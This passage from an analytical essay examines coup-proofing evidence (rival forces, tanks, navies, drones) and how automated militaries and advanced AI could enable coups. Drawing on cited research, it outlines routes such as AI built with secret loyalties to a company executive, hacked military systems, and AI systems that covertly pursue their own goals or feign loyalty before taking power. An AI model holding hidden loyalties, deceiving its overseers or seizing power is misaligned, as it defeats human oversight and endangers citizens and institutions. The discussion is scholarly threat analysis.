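That difference makes the risks hard to add up. In an earlier invented example, a rival force cut a ruler's yearly risk of being overthrown from 2% to 1.4%. In Powell's estimates, going from one force to two raises the yearly risk of a new civil conflict by 0.7 percentage points. These changes are similar in size, but a successful coup always removes the ruler, while most conflicts that kill 25 people don't. A ruler may therefore benefit from adding a rival force even if many other people die in the conflicts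 that result.

Preventing coups can also prevent some civil wars. Powell estimated a 7.7% chance that a conflict would begin in a year with a coup attempt, compared with 1.3% in a year without one. He warns that this difference exaggerates the effect, since a coup that kills 25 people can itself count as a conflict. Rival forces would offset some of the harm they do in war and rebellion if they made coup attempts rarer, but De Bruin found that they don't, which suggests that this benefit is often small.

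In his dissertation, Powell found that autocrats were more likely to face an insurgency when they coup-proofed heavily and were at high risk of a coup. Powell (2017) likewise argues that the effect on civil war depends on how much the ruler has to fear from his officers. This makes sense if part of the problem is that rulers who fear a coup are unwilling to send their best forces to fight rebels. A ruler who has several armed forces but isn't worried about a coup can send the best of them.

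Mali shows that coup-proofing can weaken an army against rebels and still fail to prevent a coup. In 2012 the country had an army of 7,300 and paramilitary forces of 4,800, including the presidential guard, and had gone two decades without a successful coup. But the regular army was struggling against a rebellion in the north, and soldiers complained that President Amadou Toumani Touré was fighting the war for his own political benefit. They overthrew him in March. The guard stayed loyal, but its counter-coup failed. When an army is too weak to defeat rebels, the humiliation can give its officers a new reason to stage the coup that the ruler was trying to prevent.

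### Protection from allies and special weapons

A ruler who doesn't trust his army with the means to win a war can look for other ways to deter foreign enemies. Brown, Fariss and McMahon (2016), in *Recouping after Coup-Proofing*, argue that governments that have weakened their armies to prevent coups seek alliances and chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. A small, closely watched unit can control such weapons, and an ally's army has less reason to overthrow the ruler than his own. Sudduth reports that global data from 1970 to 2001 support the argument.

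These substitutes could explain why some coup-proofed states survive in dangerous regions. But an alliance may also come before the coup-proofing, because a ruler with a powerful protector can more safely divide his own army. Both probably happened in South Vietnam. Its rulers relied on American protection because their army was weak, and this protection allowed them to keep it that way. When South Vietnamese units fought badly, the United States tended to send more help, so South Vietnam's rulers had less reason to reform them.

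Most of these substitutes are much less useful against rebels. A nuclear weapon can deter an invading army, but a government can hardly use one on its own villages. Allies can send troops, as the Americans did, but they can also withdraw them.

### When a strong army is safer for the ruler

An invented example shows how the outside threat changes a ruler's best choice. With a strong army, the yearly risk of a coup is 6%, and weakening the army would cut it to 3%. The country also has a dangerous neighbour, and the risk of defeat is 2% with the strong army and 8% with the weakened one. Suppose defeat always removes the ruler and the risks of coup and defeat are independent.

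| | Strong army | Weakened army |
|---|---|---|
| Ruler survives the year, with an outside enemy | 0.94 × 0.98 = 0.921 | 0.97 × 0.92 = 0.892 |
| Ruler survives the year, without one | 0.94 | 0.97 |

A ruler is safer with a strong army if he has an enemy next door, but otherwise he is safer with a weak one. Coup-proofing can therefore make sense for a ruler with peaceful neighbours, even though it wastes much of the country's defence spending.

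The example's result depends heavily on the assumption that defeat always removes the ruler. Sudduth cites research suggesting that leaders of coup-proofed regimes often suffer little for losing a war, because they have left nobody able to punish them. Saddam Hussein lost the Gulf War in 1991 and ruled for another twelve years. If only half of all defeats removed the ruler in the example, his chance of survival would be about 0.931 with either army, and he would have almost no reason to prefer the better one.

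Talmadge adds that a coup can remove a ruler overnight, while wars and rebellions usually give him time to respond. She therefore expects rulers who seriously fear a coup to guard against it first, even when they have powerful enemies abroad. Saddam relaxed his coup-proofing only after about six years of a disastrous war, and then only for the Republican Guard.

The example also assumes that the strong army's coup risk is 6% whether or not there is an enemy. McMahon and Slantchev dispute this assumption in their formal model of the guardianship dilemma. In their model, officers who overthrow the government still face the enemy, so they must win the coup and then the war. A coup therefore becomes less attractive as the enemy becomes more dangerous.

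A sketch much simpler than their model shows how this could work. Suppose a coup has a 50% chance of success, ruling the country is worth 10 to the officers, and serving a surviving government is worth 4. Without an enemy, a coup is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5, so they attempt one. Now add an enemy that a united army would hold off 90% of the time, but an army that had just fought over the palace only 60% of the time. The two choices are now worth

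- coup: 0.5 × 0.6 × 10 = 3
- loyalty: 0.9 × 4 = 3.6

and the officers stay loyal. If this reduced the coup risk in the earlier example from 6% to 3%, the ruler with a strong army would survive with probability 0.97 × 0.98 = 0.951. He would have no reason to weaken it at all.

McMahon and Slantchev argue that the danger comes from uncertainty about the threat. A ruler may build a strong army against an enemy that his generals know is weak. If they are sure they could hold it off 90% of the time even after a coup, the coup is worth 0.5 × 0.9 × 10 = 4.5 to them, more than staying loyal is. The ruler has then armed generals who have less reason to be loyal than he thinks.

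Talmadge and Piplani (2016), in *When War Helps Civil–military Relations*, found that the risk of a coup falls during long wars between states. This fits the model, but they explain it differently. They argue that war closes off many of the ways officers and politicians plan and carry out coups. A general at the front may be as disloyal as before but have no troops near the capital. The finding therefore supports the claim that an outside enemy can protect a ruler, but not necessarily that it makes his officers loyal.

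South Vietnam had repeated coups despite facing a deadly enemy, but its officers could expect American forces to keep the North out while they fought each other for power. An ally's promise to prevent defeat may remove one of the officers' best reasons not to attempt a coup.

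## Did tanks and armoured vehicles make coups less likely?

Choulis and colleagues found that countries with more armoured vehicles per soldier had fewer coup attempts. Yet by the logic of the guardianship dilemma, a ruler who buys tanks should face more coups, because tanks strengthen the army, whereas much coup-proofing weakens it. Mechanization is the closest measured precedent for replacing soldiers with machines, because vehicles let an army become more powerful with fewer troops, although the vehicles in the data had crews.

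### What the study measured

Mechanization here means the number of armoured vehicles per 100 ground combat soldiers. Choulis and colleagues took the figures from *The Military Balance*, a yearly survey of the world's armed forces. Earlier researchers had coded the odd-numbered years up to 2001, and Choulis and colleagues extended the series to 2019. They gave each even-numbered year the average of the years on either side, since the ratio changes slowly.

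The predictions in the table come from a model with a full set of controls, which uses 4,415 of the 6,153 country-years in the data and stops in 2014.

| Armoured vehicles per 100 ground troops | Predicted risk of a coup attempt in a given year |
|---|---|
| None | 3.5% |
| About 3 (more than in three-quarters of country-years) | 1.8% |
| The highest level in the data | 0.6% |

The first few vehicles matter most, because the model uses a logarithm. If v is the number of vehicles per 100 soldiers, the odds of an attempt are proportional to

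1 / (1 + v)^0.523.

Going from no vehicles to 3 cuts the odds of a coup roughly in half, and going from 3 to 15 halves them again. The estimate is fairly imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 16% to 72% for the reduction from the first 3 vehicles.

The model holds constant the country's military spending, income, population and type of government, recent armed conflict and mass protest, and the time since the last coup. Choulis and colleagues also tried many other versions. They dropped the most mechanized countries, in case the result came from countries like the United States that rarely face coups. They also adjusted for rival armed forces, spending per soldier, foreign threats and the country's former colonial ruler. In every version, countries with more mechanized armies had fewer coup attempts.

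These checks make it unlikely that the result depends on one choice of model, but they are weaker evidence that tanks prevent coups. Because mechanization changes so slowly, comparing each country only with itself would give very imprecise estimates, so Choulis and colleagues used random effects instead. The evidence therefore comes largely from differences between countries. An army with hundreds of working tanks needs mechanics, spare parts and reliable funding, and a state that can provide these may be harder to overthrow for other reasons. Adjusting for income removes only part of this difference in state capacity.

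Rulers who trust their officers may be more willing to buy them tanks. Choulis and colleagues estimated a model in which mechanization and coup risk could each affect the other, and the result held. However, such models rest on assumptions that are hard to check.

Including mechanization in a statistical model improves coup forecasts only slightly. A standard score for these models is the chance that they assign a higher risk to a randomly chosen year with a coup attempt than to one without. On data held back for testing, adding mechanization raised the average score from 0.817 to 0.822, and in three of the ten runs the model did better without it.

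### Why might tanks prevent coups?

One of Singh's three views is that coups are like battles, in which case armour should help the plotters. In Greece in 1967, tanks occupied the ministries and nobody had the means to oppose them. In Chile in 1973, tanks shelled the presidential palace after Salvador Allende refused to surrender. But if this were the main effect of tanks, armies that are more mechanized would attempt more coups. They do not, so either few officers attempt a coup because of the extra force, or something else outweighs its effect.

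Tanks might also make officers more content. The political scientist Samuel Huntington advised new democracies to "give them toys", meaning modern weapons that would please officers and keep them busy learning to use them. Arms purchases also bring bribes, which generals don't want to risk losing. Higher military spending can't explain the result, because the model holds it constant, but officers might still prefer a budget that buys tanks to one of the same size that buys barracks. Choulis and colleagues doubt this because tanks don't improve anyone's living conditions, but that argument applies better to sergeants than to generals who take bribes on arms contracts.

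Or the cause might be training. Tank officers have to master difficult equipment, often far from the capital, and may come to think of politics as someone else's job. But *Pitfalls of Professionalism?*, by Böhmelt, Escribà Folch and Pilster, finds an association between military academies and coups, which suggests that professional training doesn't reliably have this effect. Choulis and colleagues adjusted for several rough measures of professionalism, and their result hardly changed.

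They prefer a fourth explanation, that officers fear what would happen if the army split. The political scientist Barbara Geddes argued that nothing is worse for an army as an institution than a civil war between its units. Tanks make such a war much bloodier. When General Tanai attempted a coup in Kabul in 1990, his tank brigade fought heavy battles with the armoured units of a paramilitary police force.

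Tanks also make it harder for plotters to hide a coup or bluff about their strength. Tanks need large bases, usually outside the city, and people notice when they leave. The plotters in Ghana in 1966 sent infantry against the president's residence for this reason. Senior officers know roughly how many armoured vehicles each unit has, so they can judge whether a rebel who claims to control the army could defeat the rest of it.

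### Starting a coup and joining one

The earlier algebra helps to show why fear of a battle could reduce coup attempts. A plotter can avoid the battle by never starting a coup, but an officer who has to respond to one doesn't have that option.

Suppose a plotter gains 10 if the rest of the army follows him and loses 6 if it doesn't. Starting is the better bet when his estimate of the chance that it will follow is above

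6 / (6 + 10) = 0.375.

Now give the army tanks, and suppose that any officer who ends up fighting the rest of it loses another 4, in dead comrades and wrecked units. The plotter's threshold rises to

10 / (10 + 10) = 0.5.

The officer in the earlier example had to pick a side once the coup was under way, and joined if he thought it more than 60% likely that the others would. He can lose the extra 4 on either side, by joining a coup that the others resist or by resisting one that they join. His threshold becomes

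(6 + 4) / (6 + 4 + 3 + 4 + 1) = 0.56,

slightly lower than before. In this example, the fear of a battle makes plotters less willing to start a coup but does little to make other officers resist one.

That fits Choulis and colleagues' finding that mechanization was associated with fewer coup attempts but had no clear effect on whether an attempt succeeded. The fit is only suggestive, because other explanations are also consistent with this finding. For example, if tanks are hard to bring into a city, the weakest plotters may give up and the stronger ones may succeed less often, so the overall success rate could stay the same.

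The study can't separate fear of a battle from the difficulty of achieving surprise. No worldwide data record which units have the vehicles or where they keep them, so Choulis and colleagues used proxies such as country size. Their data also don't show what officers feared. A more direct test would check whether coup attempts kill more soldiers in mechanized armies, and whether officers who refused to join gave fear of a battle as their reason.

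### Turkey, July 2016

At about ten on the evening of 15 July 2016, fighter jets flew over Ankara, the Turkish capital, and tanks stopped traffic on Istanbul's Bosphorus bridges. Hürriyet Daily News' *Military says 8,651 soldiers participated in Turkey’s coup attempt* gives the Turkish General Staff's count of the plotters' forces: 74 tanks, 246 armoured vehicles, 37 helicopters and 35 planes, 24 of them fighters. That is nearly 4 tanks or armoured vehicles for every 100 participants. The General Staff said the participants made up 1.5% of the armed forces, though it had an obvious interest in making the rebels look like a small minority.

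Civilians stopped many of the tanks. Esen and Gumuscu (2017) recount in *Turkey* that ruling-party organizers in Ankara's Mamak district contacted 105,000 members within half an hour, and thousands of people blocked the gate of the local army base before the tanks could leave. Local authorities parked construction machinery across the gates of other bases. In Istanbul alone, they used 6,000 trucks and earthmovers to block roads, helipads and communications sites.

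A tank can push through a crowd if its driver is willing to kill people. Some of the rebel soldiers handed over their weapons rather than fire on civilians, while others shot civilians or drove over them. Esen and Gumuscu put the dead on the government's side at 173 civilians, 62 police officers and 5 soldiers.

Choulis and colleagues use Turkey to illustrate how destructive fighting between armoured units can be, and such units did clash in several places. But if only five of the dead on the government's side were soldiers, most of the deaths did not come from soldiers killing each other, though this count excludes the plotters' dead. Turkey is better evidence that tanks are easy to see and block in a city. It is weak evidence about tanks in general, because the coup had other problems. Mid-level officers led it, the top commanders refused to support it, and President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan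 had left his hotel before the rebels raided it.

Trucks couldn't stop the rebels' aircraft. According to Kinney, rebel helicopters fired on crowds and on the parliament building, and one attacked the Ankara police headquarters, but the plotters still didn't gain control of the streets. The government also had aircraft and tanks with willing crews. In *Why Turkey’s Coup d’État Failed*, Luttwak (2016) blamed the plotters for leaving those forces able to move, although he thought failing to seize Erdoğan first was a worse mistake.

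The crowd at Mamak could have held an automated column there all night if its instructions were to stop for people. If its instructions were to keep going, there would have been no driver to refuse. The trucks might have stopped it in either case.

### Armour and insurgents

Armour may also make armies worse at fighting rebels. States routinely defeated insurgents in the nineteenth century but did so less and less often in the twentieth. Jason Lyall and Isaiah Wilson, in *Rage Against the Machines* (2009), argue that mechanization after the First World War was mainly responsible. Soldiers who live on remote bases, travel in armoured vehicles and get their supplies from outside have little contact with local people, so they struggle to find out who the rebels are. Other research cited by Choulis and colleagues links mechanization to longer civil wars.

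Researchers still disagree about how mechanization affects the fight against insurgents. A mechanized army might punish whole villages if it can't identify rebels, or its strength might win over civilians who want to be on the winning side, leaving it less need to coerce them. Mehrl (2023), in *Rage and the Machines?*, tested both ideas by tracking changes within each conflict between 1989 and 2016. When government forces became more mechanized, there was no clear change in how many civilians they killed, but rebels killed more. Mehrl takes this as a sign that armour helps governments fight, since rebels who are losing support and resources tend to turn on civilians. Van Wie reports that American armoured units were associated with lower rates of civilian casualties than units on foot or in lighter vehicles. Neither result shows that mechanized armies defeat insurgents more often.

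If Lyall and Wilson are right, a ruler who mechanizes his army lowers his risk of a coup but raises his risk of losing to rebels, much as Powell found with rival forces. Automated weapons could ease the information problem, because a drone can watch a village for hours, or worsen it, because shopkeepers won't tell a drone which of their customers are strangers.

### Ships, aircraft and drones

Böhmelt, Pilster and Tago, in *Naval Forces and Civil-Military Relations*, found that countries with larger navies relative to their armies had more coup attempts between 1970 and 2007, even though a warship is far more equipment than crew. This suggests that replacing men with equipment is not enough to prevent coups. Their explanation is that navies tend to recruit from the urban middle class and keep their bases near it, so naval officers are more likely to take up its grievances. The Ottoman sultan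 Abdul Hamid II, who knew that many graduates of the military colleges were liberals, kept his fleet in dock in case its crews shelled the palace.

This is compatible with the finding on tanks because it concerns the navy's size rather than its equipment. But it suggests that the social ties of the people who operate the weapons can matter more than the weapons.

The evidence on air forces is thinner. *The Role of the Air Force in the Conduct of the Coup* (Cranston-Cuebas, 2018), an undergraduate thesis, uses cases from Morocco, Iraq and Iran to argue that air forces attempt coups readily but seldom succeed, and that scholars overlooked them by concentrating on successful coups. Three selected cases can't establish a success rate, but the pattern is plausible because aircraft can't occupy a ministry or guard a prisoner. Drones share this limitation, though armed ground robots might not. *The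 drone revolution?* cites an assessment that drones remained less important than infantry in the Nagorno-Karabakh war because they couldn't hold territory.

No study seems to have done for drones what Choulis and colleagues did for tanks. The nearest research concerns repression. Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann (2016), in *Drone Proliferation Matters, But Not For the Reasons You Think*, point out that large numbers of soldiers have often refused to fire on their fellow citizens. With drones, a ruler has fewer people to persuade, and he can put them all in one place where his most loyal officers can supervise them. A ruler could use the same arrangement against rebel soldiers, but this is an argument about how drones work, and nobody has tested it on coups.

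Autocrats do seem to want armed drones. *A global time-series analysis of armed uninhabited aerial vehicle proliferation* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2022) found that regime type had no effect on which countries sought or acquired them between 1994 and 2010, but that non-democracies became more likely to do so afterwards. That could be because autocrats distrust their soldiers, or because new suppliers became willing to sell drones to autocrats.

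Drones can also help people resist a coup. Radio Free Asia's *Despots face a security rethink in the age of drones* (2025), an opinion piece, argues that Myanmar's junta, which took power in a 2021 coup, would have beaten its opponents much sooner if they had lacked drones. Schwartz, Chin and Bartos cite a count of 91 non-state groups that had launched drone attacks by 2023, up from six in 2018. Very few such groups could ever obtain a tank battalion. Officers who seize a capital may now have to expect years of armed resistance, which could deter some of them.

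### Would automated weapons have the same effect?

Fear of killing comrades would deter coups less if machines did the fighting. In the example above, the prospect of a tank battle raised the plotter's threshold from 37.5% to 50%. If he would lose mostly hardware in that battle, the threshold falls back towards 37.5%, and he will attempt coups that the commander of a tank brigade would not. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) similarly argues that a strong country will find it politically easier to invade a weak one when machines take most of the risk. Some fear would remain, because a battle between robots in a capital city would still kill civilians and any human soldiers nearby. If only the plotters had robots, loyal troops would suffer most of the deaths, so they would have more reason to give in.

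Automated weapons would give plotters more force, as tanks do, but would take fewer people to operate. A colonel who wants to use tanks has to find crews willing to drive them.

How easily plotters could achieve surprise depends on the type of machine. Heavy robotic vehicles would still have to drive in from distant bases, and people could block the road with trucks. Plotters could launch small drones from inside the city. Officers would also find it harder to judge who was going to win. They can count a rival's tanks and assume that his crews will probably follow him, but they can't learn who holds the control credentials by counting drones. This uncertainty might make commanders more cautious, or it might make it easier for a plotter to bluff.

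Generals may enjoy having expensive robots as much as they enjoyed having tanks, and the contracts will offer the same chances for bribes. But an officer loses his command if the ruler replaces his regiment with machines, and he may be as angry as one whose budget goes to a new militia. Any effect of training would depend on the technicians, who may be civilians with no military tradition of staying out of politics.

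The statistics don't show how these effects would add up, because the formula describes armies in which every extra vehicle also meant another crew who could refuse to drive it. In the formula, the risk of a coup approaches zero as the number of vehicles per soldier grows, but this isn't evidence that an army made up only of machines would be safe from coups.

Such an army may also be a long way off. *Ghost in the Machine* (2025) argues that a war for national survival between technologically equal enemies would still require large numbers of people. If so, a ruler with a dangerous neighbour would have to keep a human army alongside his machines. Its officers would still fear fighting one another, but a plotter who controlled the machines might not need them to join him.

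## Who could stage a coup with an automated force?

Officers lead most coups because they have soldiers to command. Whoever holds the control credentials for an automated force can command it, even without having served in an army. That person could be a general, a president, the head of an AI company or a hacker working for a foreign government. Nobody has yet seized power this way, so arguments about these new plotters can't be checked against past cases.

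### How far armies have replaced soldiers

Ukraine is among the world leaders in battlefield robots, which it uses mostly to carry supplies and evacuate the wounded. Its ground robots had completed more than 100,000 front-line missions by 20 August 2026, according to *Ukraine’s Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026). In the 3rd Assault Brigade, about 95% of tasks were deliveries or evacuations, and 2% were combat. KATC's *Ukraine's ground robots now running 9,000 missions a month* reports that 167 units use them. *‘Robots don’t bleed’* (Kottasová, Tarasova-Markina and Butenko, 2026) describes an operation in which a pilot miles behind the front took two Russian soldiers prisoner. A commander in the 3rd Assault Brigade told the reporters that he aimed to replace a third of the infantry with drones and robots this year, though Robert Tollast, a land warfare expert at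 a British think tank, thought ground robots would struggle to hold territory. Ukraine is also short of machines. Its target is 50,000 ground robots by the end of 2026, but taking over most front-line deliveries would require 150,000 to 200,000 a year, according to *צבא של רובוטים*, a report by the Israeli news site Srugim.

These machines are not yet an automated force, because each still has a human pilot who could refuse to take part in a coup.

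### Four routes to power

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes four ways someone could seize power with military AI. It considers AI systems that outperform the best human experts at designing weapons, planning and hacking, and that can run robots capable of replacing soldiers completely. Such systems would be far more capable than those of April 2025, when the three wrote, but they noted that many researchers thought them plausible within five or ten years. An army wouldn't have to automate all its units for a coup to succeed, because past plotters have won with a few battalions by keeping the others from intervening.

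| Route | Likeliest plotter | What he needs |
|---|---|---|
| A command structure that obeys one person | Head of state or senior military official | Authority over the machines, and rules that put his orders first |
| Secret loyalties | Executive of a leading AI company | Control over how the company builds its AI systems |
| Intrusion into military systems | Someone with exclusive access to the best hacking tools | Weaknesses that many of the army's machines have in common |
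| Rapid private build-up | Executive of a dominant AI company, or an official who controls procurement | AI that can design weapons, and factories that can make them |

A command structure that obeys one person can arise openly. A head of state is often the formal head of the armed forces, so he has a respectable reason to ask for machines that put his orders first. Designers may also find it hard to specify when a machine should refuse an order. In 2025, military AI followed instructions, and human operators were responsible for judging whether those instructions were legal. A machine that judged legality itself might have to decide, in a constitutional crisis, whether the president or the supreme court was right about the law, and an army may not want to trust it with that decision. In one scenario from Davidson and colleagues, an army under threat from a rival power hurriedly buys robots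 trained to obey both the law and the head of state, and nobody makes clear which comes first.

The people best placed to stop such a coup would have to act years in advance. They include the officers and lawyers who write the machines' requirements and the legislators who pay for the machines. Once the machines are in service, hardly anyone can block an illegal order except the people who share the credentials or can switch the machines off.

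An executive at an AI company has no authority over an army, so he would need machines with a secret loyalty to him. He could begin long before the army bought any machines. If AI systems did most of his company's research, he could order one generation of them to build the loyalty into the next, and a later generation might design the army's weapons. Davidson and colleagues thought this would have been very hard to do unnoticed in 2025, because it took a lot of technical work and the known examples of deceptive AI were easy to detect.

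The company's engineers, outside auditors or the army's own testers could stop him. But engineers lose that power if AI systems take over their jobs, and auditors may have weaker AI than the company they are checking. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that the most advanced systems will first exist inside the companies that develop them, and that some may never leave. A few people there could gain a great deal of power before anyone outside noticed. An army's exposure to secret loyalties may therefore depend on staffing decisions at a company it doesn't control.

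Intrusion means taking over machines that somebody else commands. The plotter would need much better hacking tools than the defenders, and could have them if only a few officials or executives had access to the most capable AI. If one company's AI had designed most of the forces, they would probably share weaknesses, so one intrusion could disable or capture several of them at once. Foreign governments have a motive to try this too. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a cyberattack is especially attractive to an enemy because it can give him control of a country's weapons, rather than only disabling them. Security staff could prevent an intrusion by finding the flaws first, and operators might disconnect machines that behaved strangely. Any units that don't run on the captured software could fight back.

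A plotter could also build a force of his own. Until now this has taken many people and a long time, so governments could notice and stop it. Davidson and colleagues argue that AI could design the weapons and robots could make them with little human help. The plotter might be an executive whose company already owns the factories, or an official who abuses the procurement system to equip a personal guard. In this case the regular army may still be human and is not under his control, so far more people could stop him, including his suppliers, factory inspectors and the soldiers he would have to defeat.

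A private build-up also depends on the boldest assumptions. Davidson and colleagues assume that AI from a single project could contribute more to weapons research in months than the rest of the world does in a decade. If they are wrong, a private army will remain slow to build and hard to hide. Even Ukraine, which is at war, took six months to sign contracts for about 25,000 ground robots, twice its total for 2025, according to Srugim.

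Only some of these plotters would be staging a coup as Powell and Thyne define it. A general who turned obedient machines on the government would fit the definition. A president who did the same would be carrying out a self-coup. The head of a company would not normally fit, because he or she is not usually a member of the state elite. A foreign government that captured the army by hacking would be closer to an invader, like the Tanzanian army that overthrew Idi Amin. Datasets of coups therefore contain few or no attempts by most of these plotters, and the success rates in those datasets can't be used to predict how they would fare.

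### Battle, election and coordination with machines

Singh's three views of a coup would all need adjusting for an automated force. If a coup is like an election, its outcome depends on what officers think of the government, but their opinions would matter less because the plotters would need so few officers. If it is like a battle, the outcome depends on strength. Strength would matter more with an automated force, partly because it also affects what officers expect of each other, which decides the outcome if a coup is like a coordination game.

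The army officer in the earlier example (L = 6, M = 3, W = 1) joined a coup if he thought it more than 60% likely to succeed. Success depended on whether his colleagues joined, so there were two stable outcomes, everybody joining and nobody joining. Now suppose the plotters control machines that would win 70% of the time even if no officer joined. Every officer then knows that the coup has at least a 70% chance whatever the others do, so they all join.

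Suppose instead that the ruler controls the machines, and that they would defeat the coup 70% of the time even if every officer joined it. The coup's chance is then at most 30%, and nobody joins. To take part at those odds, an officer would have to gain more than 11 from a successful coup, where he gained 1 before, since

6 / (6 + 3 + 11) = 0.30.

Very few officers are likely to want a change of government that badly. If either side has a strong enough automated force, only one of the two stable outcomes remains, and whoever holds the credentials to command that force decides which.

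The example assumes that officers know who controls the machines and how well they fight. If they don't, plotters can bluff about having the credentials, as earlier plotters bluffed about how much of the army had joined them. AI may also help them bluff. In another scenario from Davidson and colleagues, a group of officers hacks an AI adviser that most of the army relies on and uses it to tell everyone at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. They succeed without automated weapons. Earlier plotters seized television stations to exploit the same uncertainty, but this message reaches each commander privately, from a source he is used to trusting.

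The people who hold the credentials would still have to coordinate. In the earlier example, each person whom the plotters approached had a 5% chance of giving them away, so a plot that needed five commanders stayed secret 77% of the time. One that needs two credential holders stays secret 90% of the time (0.95²). But if both must approve an order, either can stop the coup by refusing, whereas a battalion commander who won't join can seldom stop it on his own.

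### Why the ruler may become the likeliest plotter

A ruler who fears a coup by his officers has a good reason to replace them with machines. But each officer he replaces is also one fewer person who could refuse to take part in a self-coup. According to Davidson and colleagues, people's reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders has been a crucial check on power throughout history.

Suppose a president wants to close parliament by force. He needs 20 commanders to obey him, and each has a 10% chance of refusing. The chance that all of them obey is only 12% (0.9²⁰). If he uses machines and needs only two credential holders, the chance rises to 81%. If he has also chosen those two for loyalty, so that each has only a 2% chance of refusing, it rises to 96%. These figures are a much better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size, which they exaggerate because a ruler can survive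 a few refusals and officers who watch each other tend to obey or refuse together.

The ruler also has the easiest of the four routes, a command structure that obeys one person. It requires no hidden loyalty, hacking or secret factory, and he already has a legal claim to command the machines. A colonel would first have to get hold of the credentials. Even in the scenario that Davidson and colleagues use to illustrate hacking, the plotter is a president. He is one of the few officials with access to the best hacking tools, and he uses them on his own army when the legislature opposes him.

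A ruler's purchase of the machines would not show what he meant to do with them. A president who had just survived a coup attempt would want to hold the credentials himself, even if he intended to leave office on time. He might change his mind years later if he was about to lose an election and saw that very few people could stop him. Davidson and colleagues think many people would seize power only if an easy opportunity arose, which is one reason they recommend dividing control of military AI among several officials.

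The ruler's helpers have some reason to hold back, because once he has won he could replace even his closest allies with AI systems. A promise to keep them on would be no more binding than the one plotters make to a presidential guard. If a credential holder has the same stakes as the army officer, except that he expects to lose 2 from a successful self-coup instead of gaining 1, his threshold for helping rises from 60% to 86%, as the guardsman's did. The ruler can reduce this reluctance by choosing helpers who would lose even more under anyone else.

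Courts, voters and strikers can still oppose a self-coup when the army has no soldiers. But a court needs somebody to enforce its rulings, and strikes do less damage if AI can do the strikers' jobs. So in a country that has automated much of its army and given the ruler the credentials to control it, the ruler probably has the best opportunity to seize power illegally. The data on coups can't show how many rulers would take that opportunity.

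### Machines that still need people

The political scientist Jon Lindsay doubts that armies can replace people on anything like this scale. In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, he argues that AI automates prediction, which is only one part of making a decision. People still have to supply good data and judge which outcomes are worth having. Companies can often do both because they work under stable laws and shared technical standards, and have millions of similar transactions to learn from. Armies have few comparable cases to learn from, their enemies deliberately change methods, and people on the same side disagree about their goals. As AI makes prediction easier, data and judgment become more valuable, so an army that adopts AI ends up "more reliant on people, not less".

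Lindsay draws on David Parnas, a computer scientist who resigned from a panel advising on the Reagan administration's missile defence programme. Parnas argued that nobody could test the system's software under realistic conditions, although it would have to work the first time. Military software usually becomes reliable because people repair it while it is in use. Programmers flew to Navy ships by helicopter to make repairs, and left debugging notes on the walls of trucks in Vietnam. A missile attack lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for this.

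This objection applies to coups at least as well as to wars. Coup attempts are rare, so designers have few examples to learn from, and plotters who rehearse in the capital will probably give themselves away. Lindsay also expects the opponents of automated forces to feed them false data and to fight in ways their designers didn't foresee. Turkish officials did something similar to human tank crews in 2016, when they parked construction machinery across the gates of army bases. An automated force that met crowds, construction machinery and contradictory orders for the first time on the night of a coup could easily fail.

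Maintenance and supply need people too. Late in 2025, a Ukrainian robot with a machine gun reportedly held a position for 45 days without infantry, but it needed maintenance and reloading every 48 hours (Kirichenko, 2026, *Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026*). Battlefield robots also often break down or get destroyed. In one rescue Bidochko describes, the Ukrainians lost six robots before a seventh brought back a soldier who had been trapped for 33 days. Mechanics, drivers and parts suppliers could refuse to work for a plotter.

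Mechanics and suppliers may not get the chance to refuse their services before a coup is over. The 2023 coup in Niger took little more than a day, so a machine that needs maintenance every 48 hours could have operated throughout without any. Mechanics and suppliers would have more power over a new government that had to keep its machines running for months. Their refusal is therefore more likely to shorten a plotter's rule than to stop him from taking power, although the risk of it might deter him from trying.

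Ukraine's experience partly supports Lindsay. He expected armies to automate logistics more easily than combat, and Ukrainian robots do far more carrying than fighting. But he thought logistics would be easier because it is sheltered from the battlefield, whereas these robots make deliveries under drone attack and rely on human pilots for judgment. He was also writing when ChatGPT was new, and progress in AI since then challenges his claim that judgment must remain human more than his claim that wars produce too little data.

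His argument is also weaker against a self-coup than against other plots. Lindsay thinks AI makes strong institutions stronger, and he calls surveillance and internal security in authoritarian states a "sweet spot" for it. Such governments have plenty of data about their citizens, and their officials agree that the regime must survive. A ruler who turns on his own parliament has similar advantages. His machines may have patrolled the capital for years, so he can test them in the streets where he would use them and describe it as policing, while a colonel or a company would have to improvise.

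### Can a ruler trust his machines?

Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, argues that autonomous AI will make authoritarian states less secure. These states keep control largely by threatening punishment, but nobody can imprison an AI agent or frighten it into a confession. They also depend on loyalty to the nation or the party, which an AI agent can only simulate. Foreign hackers can reach the systems, and an agent that has escaped control can move or multiply much faster than a human fugitive. If AI also puts many people out of work, a government that bases its legitimacy on economic growth will have more discontented citizens.

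Veitch is writing legal theory and offers no data on how secure such states are. His points about punishment and loyalty also assume that the machines will sometimes act against the ruler's wishes. A ruler doesn't need to threaten a machine that reliably carries out orders. But if the machine has its own goals, it is like the capable vizier in the earlier model, except that the ruler can't punish it. Hackers are a danger either way, because an intruder can give orders even to a perfectly obedient machine.

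Nobody can yet assume that AI systems will reliably obey. Developers have seen models overstep their instructions in tests, and Stix and colleagues warn that a company could unknowingly deploy a system that covertly pursues its own goals. A company can hold back a model that fails its tests, but an army that expects to lose a war may use one anyway. Davidson and colleagues also consider a plotter who seizes power with AI systems that only pretend to share his goals. His coup might succeed until the systems took power for themselves.

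Unreliable machines are a poor substitute for soldiers who can refuse orders. A soldier who won't fire on a crowd limits what his ruler can do, but a machine that exceeds its orders may do more harm than the ruler intended. There is also no reason to expect machines to fail more often when an order is illegal. Someone would have to design them to refuse illegal orders, and a ruler who wants them as protection from his own officers has good reason to leave that feature out.

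## Which coup-proofing methods still work on machines?

Coup-proofing works on people because they have careers to lose and can't be sure what their colleagues will do. Neither is true of a machine that only carries out orders, so each method either needs a new target or stops working. The table assumes machines that reliably obey whoever holds their control credentials. Its entries are inferred from how each method works, since there is no record of a ruler using these methods on an automated force.

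| Method | Why it works on people | Does the cause remain? | What would replace it |
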